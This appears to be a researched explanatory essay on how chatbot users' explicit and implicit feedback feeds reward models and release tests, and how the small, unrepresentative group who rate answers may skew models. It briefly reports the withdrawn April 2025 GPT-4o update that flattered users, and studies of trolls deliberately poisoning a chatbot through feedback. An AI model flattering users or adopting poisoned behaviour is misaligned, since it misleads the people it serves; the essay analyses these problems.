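# Who gives feedback to AI systems, and how an unrepresentative group of users can steer their development

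## How user feedback reaches a model, and the argument about who gives it

A language model is a program that writes text, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Meta AI is a product built around one. The companies that make chatbots collect two kinds of feedback from users. Explicit feedback is a judgment that a user chooses to give, such as a thumbs-up, a heart, a choice between two answers or a written complaint. Implicit feedback is a judgment that developers infer from a user's behaviour, such as asking the same question three times in different words. Developers use both kinds to train models, decide which version to release, and choose what to work on next.

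Explicit feedback is voluntary, so users who don't give it leave a small say in how the model changes to those who do. This raises the worry that a minority of users, unlike the majority and in some cases hostile to it, may be steering systems that everybody uses. Whether the worry is sound depends a good deal on what happens to feedback after users submit it.

### Routes from the user to the developer

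The most familiar route is the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) examines these buttons in ChatGPT. In 2023, clicking either one opened a box for written comments; a year later, a thumbs-down brought up a list of complaints to choose from. Users could not change a rating once they had sent it. In Meta AI, users could press and hold an answer and pick a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) of Meta call this a Love Reaction in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* and class it as an implicit signal. It is explicit in the sense used here, because the user chooses to give it, but their label is understandable, since someone who sends a heart at the end of a pleasant chat may not be thinking about training the model.

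ChatGPT also sometimes shows two answers to the same question and lets the user pick the better one. The choice shows which answer the user prefers for that question, while a thumbs-down alone doesn't show whether a better answer was possible.

Written reports contain the most information per user and take the most work to read. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it ran a contest for reports of risks and harms, with $500 in credits for the winners. Cooper and Zafiroglu write that feedback has since narrowed from free-form reports to text boxes to single buttons, whose output is easier to use in training.

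Users also give feedback without pressing a button, through how they behave in the product. Han and colleagues list some signals a developer might use, such as whether the user continues the conversation, the mood of the next message, and whether the user returns the next day. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes an early case, in which developers scored a chatbot's candidate replies for how well they would keep people engaged and measured success by how many users came back.

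Finally, companies can train on users' conversations. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on conversations from its products for individuals unless the user opts out, but does not train on business customers' data by default. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company uses chats from its consumer products to improve Claude if the user allows it, and excludes incognito chats. These rules affect whose conversations are used. For example, OpenAI may train on a student's chats from a free account unless she finds the setting to opt out, but it does not train on the chats of a law firm with a business contract unless the firm opts in.

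Users also give feedback in conversation without submitting it as feedback. A user who writes "no, I meant the other Springfield" has told the developer what was wrong with the last answer. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had models revise answers with and without the user's feedback, both on constructed cases with a known right answer and on natural ones. The revisions made with feedback fixed the problem significantly more often, but language models acting as judges frequently failed to detect this and preferred the version that had not fixed it. If that result holds widely, a developer cannot simply use an automated grader in place of users who give no feedback, because the grader cannot detect some of what users know about their own needs.

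### What happens to one thumbs-down

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarise a contract, spots a clause the chatbot made up, and clicks the thumbs-down. Developers publish only some of what happens next, so the account below combines details from several companies.

Users who gave a thumbs-down to a reply from BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot that Meta released in 2022, got a multiple-choice question about the reason and then a box for free text. In the training described in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), the Meta team used the thumbs and the multiple-choice answers but not the free text, where a user could have explained exactly which clause was false.

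When a user rates an answer, the company usually receives the conversation as well. Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback for research and training, among other purposes. If an OpenAI user has opted out of training but rates an answer, the company may train on the whole conversation around it, so the only conversations from opted-out users that can reach training are the ones they chose to rate. Organisations that use OpenAI's Playground, a test page for programmers, can turn on a similar feedback button that sends OpenAI the conversation up to that point, including uploaded files.

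**Filtering.** OpenAI says it reduces the personal information in its training data. Filtering out bad ratings is harder. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes a plan to judge each user by all their contributions together and drop the data of those who look untrustworthy. Han and colleagues tried a light filter on their heart-reaction data, saw only marginal gains, and left even adversarial examples in. They relied on a separate safety score later in training to limit the damage.

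**The reward model.** Developers cannot ask the contract user to grade every answer the model will ever write, so they train a second model to predict her grade, or rather the grade of users in general. This is the reward model. It reads a conversation and an answer and puts out a number. For ratings of the yes-or-no kind, the number is a probability *p* that a user would approve. During training the reward model pays a penalty of −log *p* when the user did approve and −log(1 − *p*) when the user did not. If it gave the false summary a 90% chance of approval, the thumbs-down costs it 2.3; had it said 10%, the cost would have been about 0.1. Training adjusts the model to shrink the total penalty over all the examples. For side-by-side choices developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score *r* and sets

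P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to win, and if A scores two points higher, it should win about 88% of the time.

A developer also has to decide how to treat answers and conversations that users don't rate. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017), which describes an entry in a contest for Amazon's Alexa, trained a reward model only on the 4,340 conversations that users had scored from one to five at the end. Han and colleagues instead included answers without feedback, labelling an answer 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. A 0 could therefore mean that the user disliked the answer, was indifferent to it or had never noticed the feature. They took a million examples and, because hearts are rare, raised the share of answers with hearts to a tenth. Users who never react can appear in such a dataset, but every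 answer they receive is labelled 0, so these labels don't help the reward model learn which of two answers to their questions is better.

**Preference training.** The developer now adjusts the chatbot to produce more of what the reward model scores highly and less of what it scores badly. In the Meta work, the chatbot wrote four candidate answers to each question and learned from the one the reward model scored highest, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Direct preference training skips the reward model. The developer takes pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* used a cheaper method, which leaves the chatbot unchanged, generates several replies at the moment of use and shows only the one with the highest score.

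User feedback is only one of the signals used in training. Han and colleagues combined three reward models, two of them trained on the judgments of paid raters, who judge answers under written instructions. The helpfulness model had a weight of 0.7, the safety model 0.3, and the model based on users' hearts 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same structure, with signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and adds that their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour.

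To decide whether to release a new model, OpenAI runs automated tests and safety checks, has its own experts try the model, and then runs an A/B test. A small number of users get the new version, and the company compares their thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage with those of everyone else. Meta's researchers found that they could predict the results of live tests using a reward model that predicts hearts. They computed the average heart score of ten versions of their chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts and compared it with the change in hearts that each version had brought in live tests. The correlation was 0.95, and they propose using the score, alongside other checks, to hold back versions that would do worse. The high correlation shows that the reward model can predict the behavior of users who send hearts, but it provides no information about everyone else.

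### Training, evaluation and product priorities

A single click of feedback can affect a system's development at two or three points. In a design guideline for AI products, Microsoft distinguishes between using feedback to train a system and using it to evaluate the system and decide on deployment. Managers also read complaints when planning what to fix. The same unrepresentative group of respondents does different damage in each of these uses.

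Training spreads a skew in user feedback to answers nobody rated, because the reward model generalises from the answers people did rate. If people who use a model for casual chat prefer exclamation marks, for example, these may also turn up in its tax advice. Optimisation can also magnify the skew, since training keeps pushing the model towards whatever raises its score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, warns that common biases in preference data pass easily into the finished model, including prefix bias, in which the opening of an answer influences people's choices too much.

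Unrepresentative feedback is less of a problem for evaluation, up to a point. Suppose respondents rate every version ten points lower than other users would, on a scale of a hundred. The old version scores 60 instead of 70 and the new one 65 instead of 75, so the new version still comes out five points ahead, as it should. The comparison can fail when respondents want different things from other users. If the 2% of users who rate anything favour the new version by 60 to 40, and the other 98% would reject it by the same margin, the ratings will clearly favour a version that only 40.4% of users want. (These numbers are invented.) An A/B test does not remove the problem, because it assigns versions at random but the users in each group still decide for themselves whether to rate.

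For product planning, it often doesn't matter who reports a problem. If the chatbot crashes on Portuguese contracts, one complaint is enough to establish that, however unusual the user who sent it. An unrepresentative group of users does harm when managers rank problems by the number of complaints, because the problems of users who rarely complain then end up at the bottom of the list.

When a company trains a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then uses the same kind of ratings to check the result, the check misses the same problems as the training. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. The update's training signals included thumbs data, and its A/B test results before launch were good.

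### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Few users give explicit feedback.
2. Those who give it differ from those who do not, in what they rate well and badly.
3. Developers act on the feedback.
4. Developers do not fully correct for the difference.
5. So the people who respond have more influence on models than their numbers warrant.

A low response rate skews a model only if the users who give feedback differ from those who don't. Pollsters can learn a good deal about millions of voters from a thousand chosen at random. Similarly, if the users who give feedback were a random sample of all users, each of them would have more influence than a silent user, but the model would come out much as if everyone had given feedback.

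How much more influence one group has than another depends on response rates. A group that makes up a share *s* of users and responds at a rate *g*, where the average rate is *a*, supplies *s* × *g*/*a* of the feedback. Suppose everyone uses the chatbot equally, but 5% of users rate 10% of the answers they get while the rest rate 1%. The 5% then supply just over a third of all ratings. If thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings carry a tenth of the weight in training, the group's ratings carry only about 3% of the total weight.

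The conclusion also includes a judgment about how much influence a group's numbers "warrant". The obvious standard is one user, one vote, but someone who relies on a chatbot all day might argue that influence should increase with use. By that standard, heavy users who rate more than others may have no excess influence. People who never use a chatbot may still be affected by it, and both standards leave them out.

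### Who has made it

The argument seems to have no standard source. Different people have stated different parts of it, some while discussing other subjects.

The earliest part of this argument appears in a footnote. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* concedes there that ignoring conversations without scores introduced a significant bias into its reward model. Microsoft's guideline warns designers that users with moderate views may not provide feedback, and advises them to add other data if they find such a bias. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023) finds it striking that "so few voices have so much power" over model behaviour, but it is referring to paid raters, not users.

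Cooper and Zafiroglu come closest to making the whole argument. They argue that ChatGPT's feedback features favour frequent users and people with experience of AI, "narrowing the group of users influencing LLM iteration". Their evidence is a survey that, as they acknowledge, does not statistically represent ChatGPT's users. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), Morandi and Viswanathan, two engineers at Cisco, describe the measurement problem in full: only a small fraction of users respond, they are not representative, and whether someone rates an answer depends on how good the answer was. They add that engineering effort drifts towards the extremes and away from typical use. This is plausible, but their experiments test ways of correcting an estimate of quality and don't observe what engineers do.

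Some research examines users who give malicious feedback. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) divides the people who talk to a public chatbot into "helpers" and "trolls", some of whom deliberately teach it bad behaviour. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) considers a coordinated attack in which the trolls outnumber everyone else.

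Outside the technical literature, the closest parallels to this argument are appeals to people who refuse to use AI. An opinion piece in Undark (2026) asks them to "demand ownership and control, not abstinence", and Beguiled by Books' *The Readers Who Should Be Shaping AI* tells book lovers that those who refuse AI are the people whose absence would hurt the debate most. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues that people who publish text that future models will learn from are voting on what those models become. hsu.cy (2025) quotes him as saying, "If you aren't writing, you're kind of abdicating the future". All three suggest that people who stay away leave the decision to others, though none discusses thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

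### What would support or defeat each premise

Testing the premise that few users give feedback requires counting the users who rate answers. The share of answers rated isn't enough, because a company could find ratings on 1% of answers either if 1% of users rate everything or if every user rates one answer in a hundred. The premise would be false if logs showed that most users rate something now and then.

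The argument requires that users who give feedback rate answers differently from how other users would. Showing that they are younger or more often men is not enough. The best test would get nearly everyone in a random sample of users to rate answers, then compare the results with volunteers' ratings of the same kinds of answers. If the two sets matched, this step of the argument would fail, however low the response rate.

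The documents from OpenAI and Meta show that some developers act on feedback, but not how much it changes a model. A developer could measure this by training the same model twice, once with the user signal and once without, and comparing the two versions' behaviour. If there were no visible difference, the premise that user feedback influences models would fail in practice, at least for training.

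Whether developers correct for the skew is the hardest thing to see from outside. They might reweight ratings by group or let experts overrule the raters without publishing anything about it, so the absence of a published account is only weak evidence that they make no correction. Better evidence would be a developer's own description of its method and a test of that method on a population whose true opinion is known.

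People often attach two further claims to the argument, and neither follows from it.

One claim in the argument is that malicious people are over-represented among those who give feedback. Showing this requires evidence that they make up a larger share of respondents than of all users, so finding some trolls in the feedback is not enough. Ju and colleagues used an even mix of helpers and trolls in their experiments, but that was a design choice, not an estimate of the real proportion. It also matters who counts as malicious. Feedback poisoning means giving ratings in order to change the model's behaviour for other people, so a rude user with honest opinions is not doing it. And if one determined person can send ten thousand ratings, counting malicious people is not enough to measure their influence.

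The other claim is that ordinary users should therefore give more feedback. This advice rests on three assumptions. The first is that the new raters would resemble the silent majority, since an appeal that reached only enthusiasts would increase the skew. The second is that training on more approval produces a better model, which the GPT-4o episode puts in doubt. The third is that the benefit exceeds what the user gives up, which may include the privacy of a conversation. OpenAI wants more feedback, and in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* it promised new ways for users to give it directly before a launch. Cooper and Zafiroglu, who state the problem best, reject this remedy. In their view, more people pressing the same buttons would still be commenting on a model's outputs, with no say over what companies build it for.

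## How few users give feedback, and why

Long before chatbots, people who ran online communities noticed that most members read but never write. Jakob Nielsen, a web usability consultant, called this pattern "participation inequality" and in 2006 summarized it as the 90-9-1 rule: 90% of users only read, 9% contribute occasionally, and 1% produce most of the content. If rating a chatbot's answers works the same way, a very small group supplies most of the ratings.

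### The 90-9-1 rule

Part of Nielsen's evidence came from Will Hill, who studied participation at Bell Communications Research in the early 1990s. According to MarketingProfs' *Jakob Nielsen on Getting More Users to Contribute*, Nielsen also used data from Wikipedia, Amazon and Technorati, a search engine for blogs. *"90-9-1" Rule for User Participation* (2010), a blog post that reprints part of his article, reports that when users are ranked from most to least active and their activity is plotted on logarithmic scales, the result is a straight line, which statisticians call a Zipf curve.

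In the simplest version of the curve, the second most active user contributes half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. On that curve, the most active 1% would supply 39% of the material in a community of 1,000 contributors and 68% in a community of a million, so contributions become more concentrated as the community grows.

The rule's round numbers are only a rough guide. *Participation Inequality* (2008) notes that Nielsen's own figure for blogs was 95% readers, not 90%. *The 1% Rule in Four Digital Health Social Networks* (van Mierlo, 2014) tested the rule on online support groups and found that it held up fairly well, with a handful of members writing the vast majority of the posts. Awan's 2007 study of jihadist forums found that 87% of users had never posted and 1% had posted 500 times or more.

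The rule concerns participation on a single site, so it can hold even though surveys of activity across the whole internet find that more people contribute. BBC research in 2012 classed only 23% of people as lurkers, and Hargittai and Walejko (2008) found that 60% of a sample of Chicago students had created some kind of content online. Someone who posts on one forum and only reads twenty others could count as a contributor in such surveys, but is a lurker on those twenty forums.

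How the rule applies to chatbots is unclear. Clicking a thumb takes far less effort than writing a post, which should raise participation. But someone who posts on a forum may get readers and replies, while someone who rates an answer usually gets neither. The rule is a reason to expect few raters, but we can't use it to estimate how many.

### Response rates for AI products

Han and colleagues report, from Meta's own data, that users sent a heart to about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages. This is a share of messages, not of conversations or users. The rate is low partly because users have to long-press a message to see the heart. It also depends on the model, and Meta later trained versions that received more hearts. Meta AI also has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, so the share of messages that get some explicit feedback is probably higher than 0.1%.

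A rate this low can still produce a lot of data. Han and colleagues' training set contained about 100,000 messages with hearts. At one heart per thousand messages, Meta would need roughly 100 million messages to collect that many, which is feasible for a company of its size. So Meta has enough ratings, but it's unclear which users they come from.

Blogs for software developers often give a higher figure, 1% to 3%. According to tianpan.co's *Why Your Thumbs-Down Data Is Lying to You* (2026), explicit feedback rates "consistently land" in that range as a share of total interactions. The post then restates this as at most three users for every 100 conversations. But the rate can differ a great deal depending on whether it is measured per interaction, conversation or user. If a user rates one of the ten answers in a conversation, the rate is 10% of answers but 100% of conversations.

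The post cites no data where it makes the claim. One of the links at its end leads to the documentation of Langfuse, which makes monitoring software for AI products. Langfuse's *User Feedback* lists "low response rates" as a drawback of explicit feedback but gives no number. Miguelañez's *Feedback Collection UX*, a post on the website of another software company, Latitude, also gives 1–3% of interactions, but later gives 4–8% for thumbs buttons. Both figures can't be true of the same product, because its total feedback rate can't be lower than the rate for its thumbs buttons alone. The post gives no source for either figure. The 1–3% may have come from some company's logs, but neither post identifies the company, the product or the date. For now the figure can't be traced to a source, so it is too weak to support an argument.

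Some products give users no way to leave feedback. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) describes an inspection of 40 popular products with AI features, and 8 had no feedback option. The developers of the others almost always asked for negative feedback, but asked for positive feedback much less often or in less detail. A low count of thumbs-up ratings may therefore be partly due to what developers chose to ask.

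### Low response rates and concentration

Meta's 0.1% of messages could come from many users or from very few. Suppose every message has the same independent chance of getting a heart. The probability that a user has sent at least one heart after receiving *m* messages is then

1 − 0.999^*m*.

That is about 10% after 100 messages and 63% after 1,000. Most regular users would eventually have sent a heart, and the premise that few users give feedback would be wrong.

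Now suppose that one user in 200 sends hearts to a fifth of the messages they get and nobody else sends any. If everyone uses the chatbot equally, hearts again go to 0.1% of messages, but they all come from 0.5% of users. The truth is probably between these cases. Some people will rate far more than others out of habit, as they do on forums.

Developers could settle this, because they know which account sent each rating. The most useful statistic would be the share of all ratings that comes from the most active 1% of raters. Calculating it requires knowing how many users have submitted feedback, and Cooper and Zafiroglu noted in 2024 that this number was not freely available for ChatGPT. The 68% from the Zipf curve is an extrapolation from how people behave in online communities and shouldn't be treated as a measurement.

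### Feedback inside conversations

Researchers have used two public collections of conversations to study how often users comment on an answer within the conversation itself. Neither collection comes from a typical group of users. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website people visit to compare and judge models. WildChat contains conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their logs.

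Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, count as feedback any part of a user's message that refers to the model's last answer. They distinguish five types:

- repeating or rephrasing the request
- pointing out an error and correcting it
- pointing out an error without correcting it
- asking for something the answer should have included
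- praise or thanks

One of the researchers read the first 300 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M that had more than one exchange. After the team removed those that were offensive or not in English, 223 remained, and 77 of those (35%) contained feedback. Of the 101 instances of feedback, 37 were rephrased requests and only 9 were positive. What counts as feedback is partly a matter of judgment. When a second person marked some of the same conversations, the agreement score was 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

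The team had a language model, Mixtral, search the whole collection for feedback using the five definitions. On the conversations that the researcher had marked by hand, Mixtral flagged 134 instances, of which 58 were correct, and missed 43 real ones. In the full collection, it flagged 173,859. Two-thirds of the conversations could not contain any feedback because the user never wrote a second message.

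Mixtral overcounted by about a third on the hand-marked sample, so the true total may be nearer 131,000. The collection contains about two million answers, at an average of two per conversation. By this rough estimate, users commented on 6% or 7% of answers.

Estimates of how often WildChat users give feedback differ widely. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, checked every user message after the first in 34 randomly chosen conversations and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, of which about 82% were neutral and 17% contained negative feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi also checked conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, but these can't show how common feedback is because they reused ones that Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found to contain it.

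The gap between 88% and 18% is too large to be due to chance, even with only 34 conversations in the smaller sample. Some of it probably comes from different definitions of feedback. Liu and colleagues count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as feedback because it implies that the plot fell short. In *WildReward*, about 14% of the neutral messages were follow-up questions about the last answer, and some of these may be similar requests. But counting all of them as feedback would raise *WildReward*'s 18% only to about 30%. The larger sample deserves more weight, and there is little evidence that users comment on most answers.

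Better software might not soon show how many users give feedback. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, improved instructions, but it still found only 36% of the feedback they had marked by hand.

Such remarks are very probably more common than button clicks, but nobody can responsibly say by what factor without counting both in the same product. A crude comparison of the 6–7% of answers in LMSYS-Chat-1M with Meta's 0.1% of messages gives a ratio of about 65 to 1. That surely exaggerates the difference, because a heart is only one kind of click and records only approval, while most remarks in conversation are complaints. Using the blogs' 1–3% instead lowers the ratio to between 2 and 7. According to tianpan.co, users rephrase questions 10 to 20 times as often as they give explicit feedback, but this figure has no source either.

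### Why users stay silent

Don-Yehiya and colleagues explain the shortage of praise by users' incentives. Users who correct a chatbot may get a better answer within seconds, but they gain nothing by thanking it. The same reasoning applies to the feedback buttons. A thumbs-down doesn't fix the current answer, and if it improves a later model, everyone benefits whether they clicked or not. With 100,000 other ratings in the training set, one person's click will hardly change what that person sees next year, so a self-interested user has little reason to click.

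Even typed corrections depend on the user expecting them to work. In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of what stops people from giving useful feedback to chatbots, one participant complained that after two or three rounds of feedback the model kept going back over its earlier answers without finding a new approach. Some participants gave up and did the work themselves. Others passed the answer along without checking it, because they were in a hurry or the task didn't matter much, so they couldn't report any errors in it. "I just copy and paste it without thinking about the feedback," one said.

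The fullest account of how people use the feedback buttons, and why some don't, is Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey of 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, six months after its launch. They advertised the survey on social media and on forums for programmers and ChatGPT enthusiasts, and recruited others through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The sample was young (78% were under 35), mostly male (63%) and largely European. Two-fifths had used tools for AI or data science before ChatGPT.

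In the survey, 84% of respondents had given feedback through ChatGPT's interface. This is not a response rate. The researchers were looking for people who had given feedback and used a screening question about it on Prolific, so a high figure was inevitable. What the survey can show is how people who give feedback go about it:

| Type of feedback in ChatGPT, 2023 | Respondents who had given it | Of those, gave it at least half the times they used ChatGPT |
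|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 76% | 53% |
| Comparing a regenerated answer with the original | 63% | 47% |
| Written comment | 29% | 26% |

These figures rely on people's recollections and count the sessions in which they gave feedback rather than the answers they rated. Someone who rates one answer out of thirty each session would truthfully report giving feedback every time. Of the 400 people who had used the thumbs, 23 said they did so every time they used ChatGPT and 48 said they did so rarely.

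Daily users were more likely than others to have used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people with earlier experience of AI tools were more likely to have written comments, though both associations were weak. Age and gender had no significant association with using the buttons.

The survey also asked people who had given no feedback for their reason, and 78 answered:

| Reason for giving no feedback | Respondents |
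|---|---|
| Did not know about the option | 27 |
| Not enough time or interest | 21 |
| Satisfied, so felt no need | 17 |
| Unsure how to give it | 7 |
| Other | 5 |
| Dissatisfied, but did not expect feedback to help | 1 |

Almost half of this group (34 of 78) either didn't know they could give feedback or didn't know how. A developer could change that with a clearer design. The 17 satisfied users are a different problem, because a developer who counts only clicks would miss their silent approval. Privacy wasn't on the list of reasons, though it may deter some people.

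Seventy-eight people is a small group. People who don't bother to click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button are also unlikely to volunteer for a survey of twenty or more questions, so the survey probably understates how many lack the time or interest to give feedback. Of the people who had used the buttons, 95% called it easy, so effort did not seem to be much of an obstacle for those who had found them.

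### What the buttons let people say

Only 38% of the respondents who had used the thumbs had ever written in the comment box that opened afterwards. The box came with checkboxes based on a standard among AI developers that answers should be helpful, honest and harmless. Users who asked for a new answer could mark it as better than the original, worse or the same. All of these features concern a single answer, so they don't suit a user who thinks, for instance, that a chatbot shouldn't give medical advice at all.

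Respondents could raise such objections in the text box, but they seldom did. Cooper and Zafiroglu asked the 152 people who had written comments why they had done so. Among the listed options, "to contribute to AI development" came first, and expressing social or ethical concerns came last. The researchers think this is because the design of the features led people to see feedback as a way to improve performance. That may be right, but the people in the sample were early adopters with an unusual interest in the technology, and they might have written similar comments whatever the design.

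Of the 152 respondents who wrote a comment, only 17 had received any follow-up from OpenAI. Users couldn't discuss an answer with each other in the interface or give feedback as a group, such as a class of students or a hospital's nurses, and people who didn't use ChatGPT had no access to the feedback buttons. About a fifth of respondents had shared their opinions elsewhere, most often on Twitter, Facebook or Reddit. Cooper and Zafiroglu could not determine whether OpenAI used any of those discussions to develop its models.

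## How the people who respond differ from everyone else

Several filters stand between the general public and the people who click a thumbs-up. Many people never use a chatbot, others use one under terms that keep their conversations out of training, and most of those who remain rate very little. The number of ratings a group supplies is roughly

people in the group × share who use the chatbot × answers each user receives × share of those answers rated.

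Because these factors multiply, moderate gaps can combine into a large one. In the United States, adults under 30 are 2.9 times as likely to use chatbots as adults of 65 and over. In a hypothetical case where the younger users also received twice as many answers each and both groups rated the same share of them, a thousand young adults would supply nearly six times as many ratings as a thousand older ones. Gaps can also cancel out if a group that is scarce among users rates answers more often than others do.

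### From the public to users

For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's own records of ChatGPT, which about 10% of the world's adults were using by July 2025. They randomly sampled 1.1 million conversations held on individual plans between May 2024 and June 2025, and took one message from each. Language models sorted the messages by topic and purpose, so no researcher read them. To estimate gender, the team compared the first names on a separate sample of 1.1 million accounts with public lists of masculine and feminine names, and excluded names they couldn't classify.

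In the first few months after ChatGPT's launch, about 80% of weekly users with classifiable names had typically masculine names. By June 2025, 48% did. Early evidence about raters, including Cooper and Zafiroglu's mostly male survey sample from May 2023, may therefore be out of date.

The gender gap in ChatGPT use has not closed everywhere. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people with typically feminine names now account for most usage worldwide, but that usage in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali is still concentrated among people with typically masculine names. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* also describes a measurable gap in India, one of the product's largest markets.

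Age differences are larger. Among users who gave their age, those between 18 and 25 sent around 46% of the messages in the study. Messages are a useful unit here because users could rate the answer to each one. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), the share of messages from people over 35 has since grown, rising over the past year in almost every country and by more than ten percentage points in France and Czechia. But people under 35 still sent the largest share in early 2026, as OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports.

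Chatterji and colleagues also ranked countries by income per person and estimated what share of each country's internet users used ChatGPT weekly. Between May 2024 and May 2025, use grew disproportionately in countries with incomes of $10,000 to $40,000 per person. This measure leaves out people who are not online. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI.

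Whether poorer countries are catching up depends on the measure. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) puts AI use at 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South, with the gap widening, while OpenAI says it is closing. Both could be right, because OpenAI uses growth rates and each country's rank in messages per person. For example, a country that goes from 2% to 6% triples its use but falls further behind one that goes from 20% to 30%.

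Language also affects who gives feedback. More than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English. But Microsoft found lower adoption, even after adjusting for income and internet access, in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text. People who find a chatbot's Lao unusable have probably stopped using it, so the developer gets no ratings from those best placed to report the problem.

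For Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), researchers surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and asked whether they ever used chatbots:

| Group of US adults | Ever use chatbots |
|---|---|
| All | 49% |
| Men | 50% |
| Women | 47% |
| Aged 18–29 | 66% |
| Aged 30–49 | 61% |
| Aged 50–64 | 42% |
| Aged 65 and over | 23% |
| Lower income | 41% |
| Middle income | 49% |
| Upper income | 66% |
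| Republican or leaning Republican | 49% |
| Democratic or leaning Democratic | 50% |

Americans of different parties are about equally likely to use chatbots, so any partisan skew among American raters would have to come from how much they use chatbots or how often they rate responses. People can also opt out of the Pew survey, which had a cumulative response rate of 3%, counting everyone who declined to join Pew's panel or later left it. But Pew invites people at random from household addresses, while a feedback button collects answers from whoever chooses to press it.

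People who don't use chatbots also hold different opinions from those who do. In Pew Research Center's *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (2026), 60% of non-users cited lack of interest as a major reason, 54% cited concern about their personal information, and 45% cited distrust of the answers. Only 5% thought it very or extremely likely that they would use a chatbot in the next year. Since many of the people who most distrust chatbots never use them, users' ratings are probably more favorable than ratings from the whole public would be.

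People can use a chatbot every day and still dislike where the industry is going, and a rating of a single answer doesn't capture that opinion. Among adults under 30, the age group most likely to use chatbots, 48% expect AI to affect society negatively, compared with 35% of those 65 and over.

Differences in how often people use chatbots add a further skew. About half of American chatbot users use one several times a week or less, while 4% of all adults report using one "almost constantly". Men and women are about equally likely to use chatbots, but 27% of men and 20% of women do so daily. With equal numbers of men and women, men would make up 57% of daily users. In Chatterji and colleagues' data, people who joined ChatGPT earlier have consistently sent more messages per day than later arrivals, so early adopters still have more chances per person to rate answers.

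The skew also differs between developers. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) found that 44% of both men and women had used ChatGPT, but 11% of men and 4% of women had used Grok, and 9% of men and 4% of women had used Claude. A finding about ChatGPT's users may therefore not apply to the people who give feedback to xAI or Anthropic.

### Whose conversations developers may train on

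OpenAI and Anthropic treat conversations differently depending on the account type, the user's settings and whether the user rated an answer. The table draws on OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* and *Is my data used for training?*, and the terms described earlier.

| Type of account | Conversations without a rating | Conversations with a rating |
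|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | OpenAI may train on them unless the user opts out | OpenAI may train on them even if the user has opted out |
| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu, and OpenAI's service for programmers | OpenAI does not train on them by default | Organisations can choose to share feedback from the Playground |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Anthropic may train on them if the user allows it | Anthropic may train on them |
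| Claude for business customers | Anthropic may train on them only if the customer allows it | Anthropic may train on them |

The largest group these rules exclude is probably people who use a chatbot through an employer, or through a university that has bought ChatGPT Edu. As a result, professional use is underrepresented in the data. On ChatGPT's individual plans, only 27% of messages in June 2025 were about work.

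Programming may be under-represented for a related reason. Technical help fell from 12% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to around 5% a year later. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers moved to code editors, autonomous coding agents and OpenAI's service for programmers, where OpenAI doesn't train on conversations by default. OpenAI doesn't lose all of this data, because its rules for individuals also cover Codex, its coding agent.

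Less is known about people who opt out. Neither company appears to have published how many do, or how they differ from other users. They are very likely more concerned about privacy than average, and they have to know that the setting exists. When Anthropic introduced training on consumer chats in August 2025, existing users got a pop-up with a switch that they had to turn off to refuse, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025). Those who wanted to keep using Claude had to choose by 28 September. Anyone who accepted without reading closely left the switch on, so those who refused were probably also more attentive.

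Chatterji and colleagues' study can't show whether people who opt out of training differ from other users, because it excluded anyone who had opted out. It also excluded users who gave an age under 18, deleted conversations, banned accounts and people who used ChatGPT without logging in. These exclusions applied to the research sample and don't show that OpenAI excludes the same groups from training. For linked teenage accounts, for instance, OpenAI lets a parent or guardian manage the training setting.

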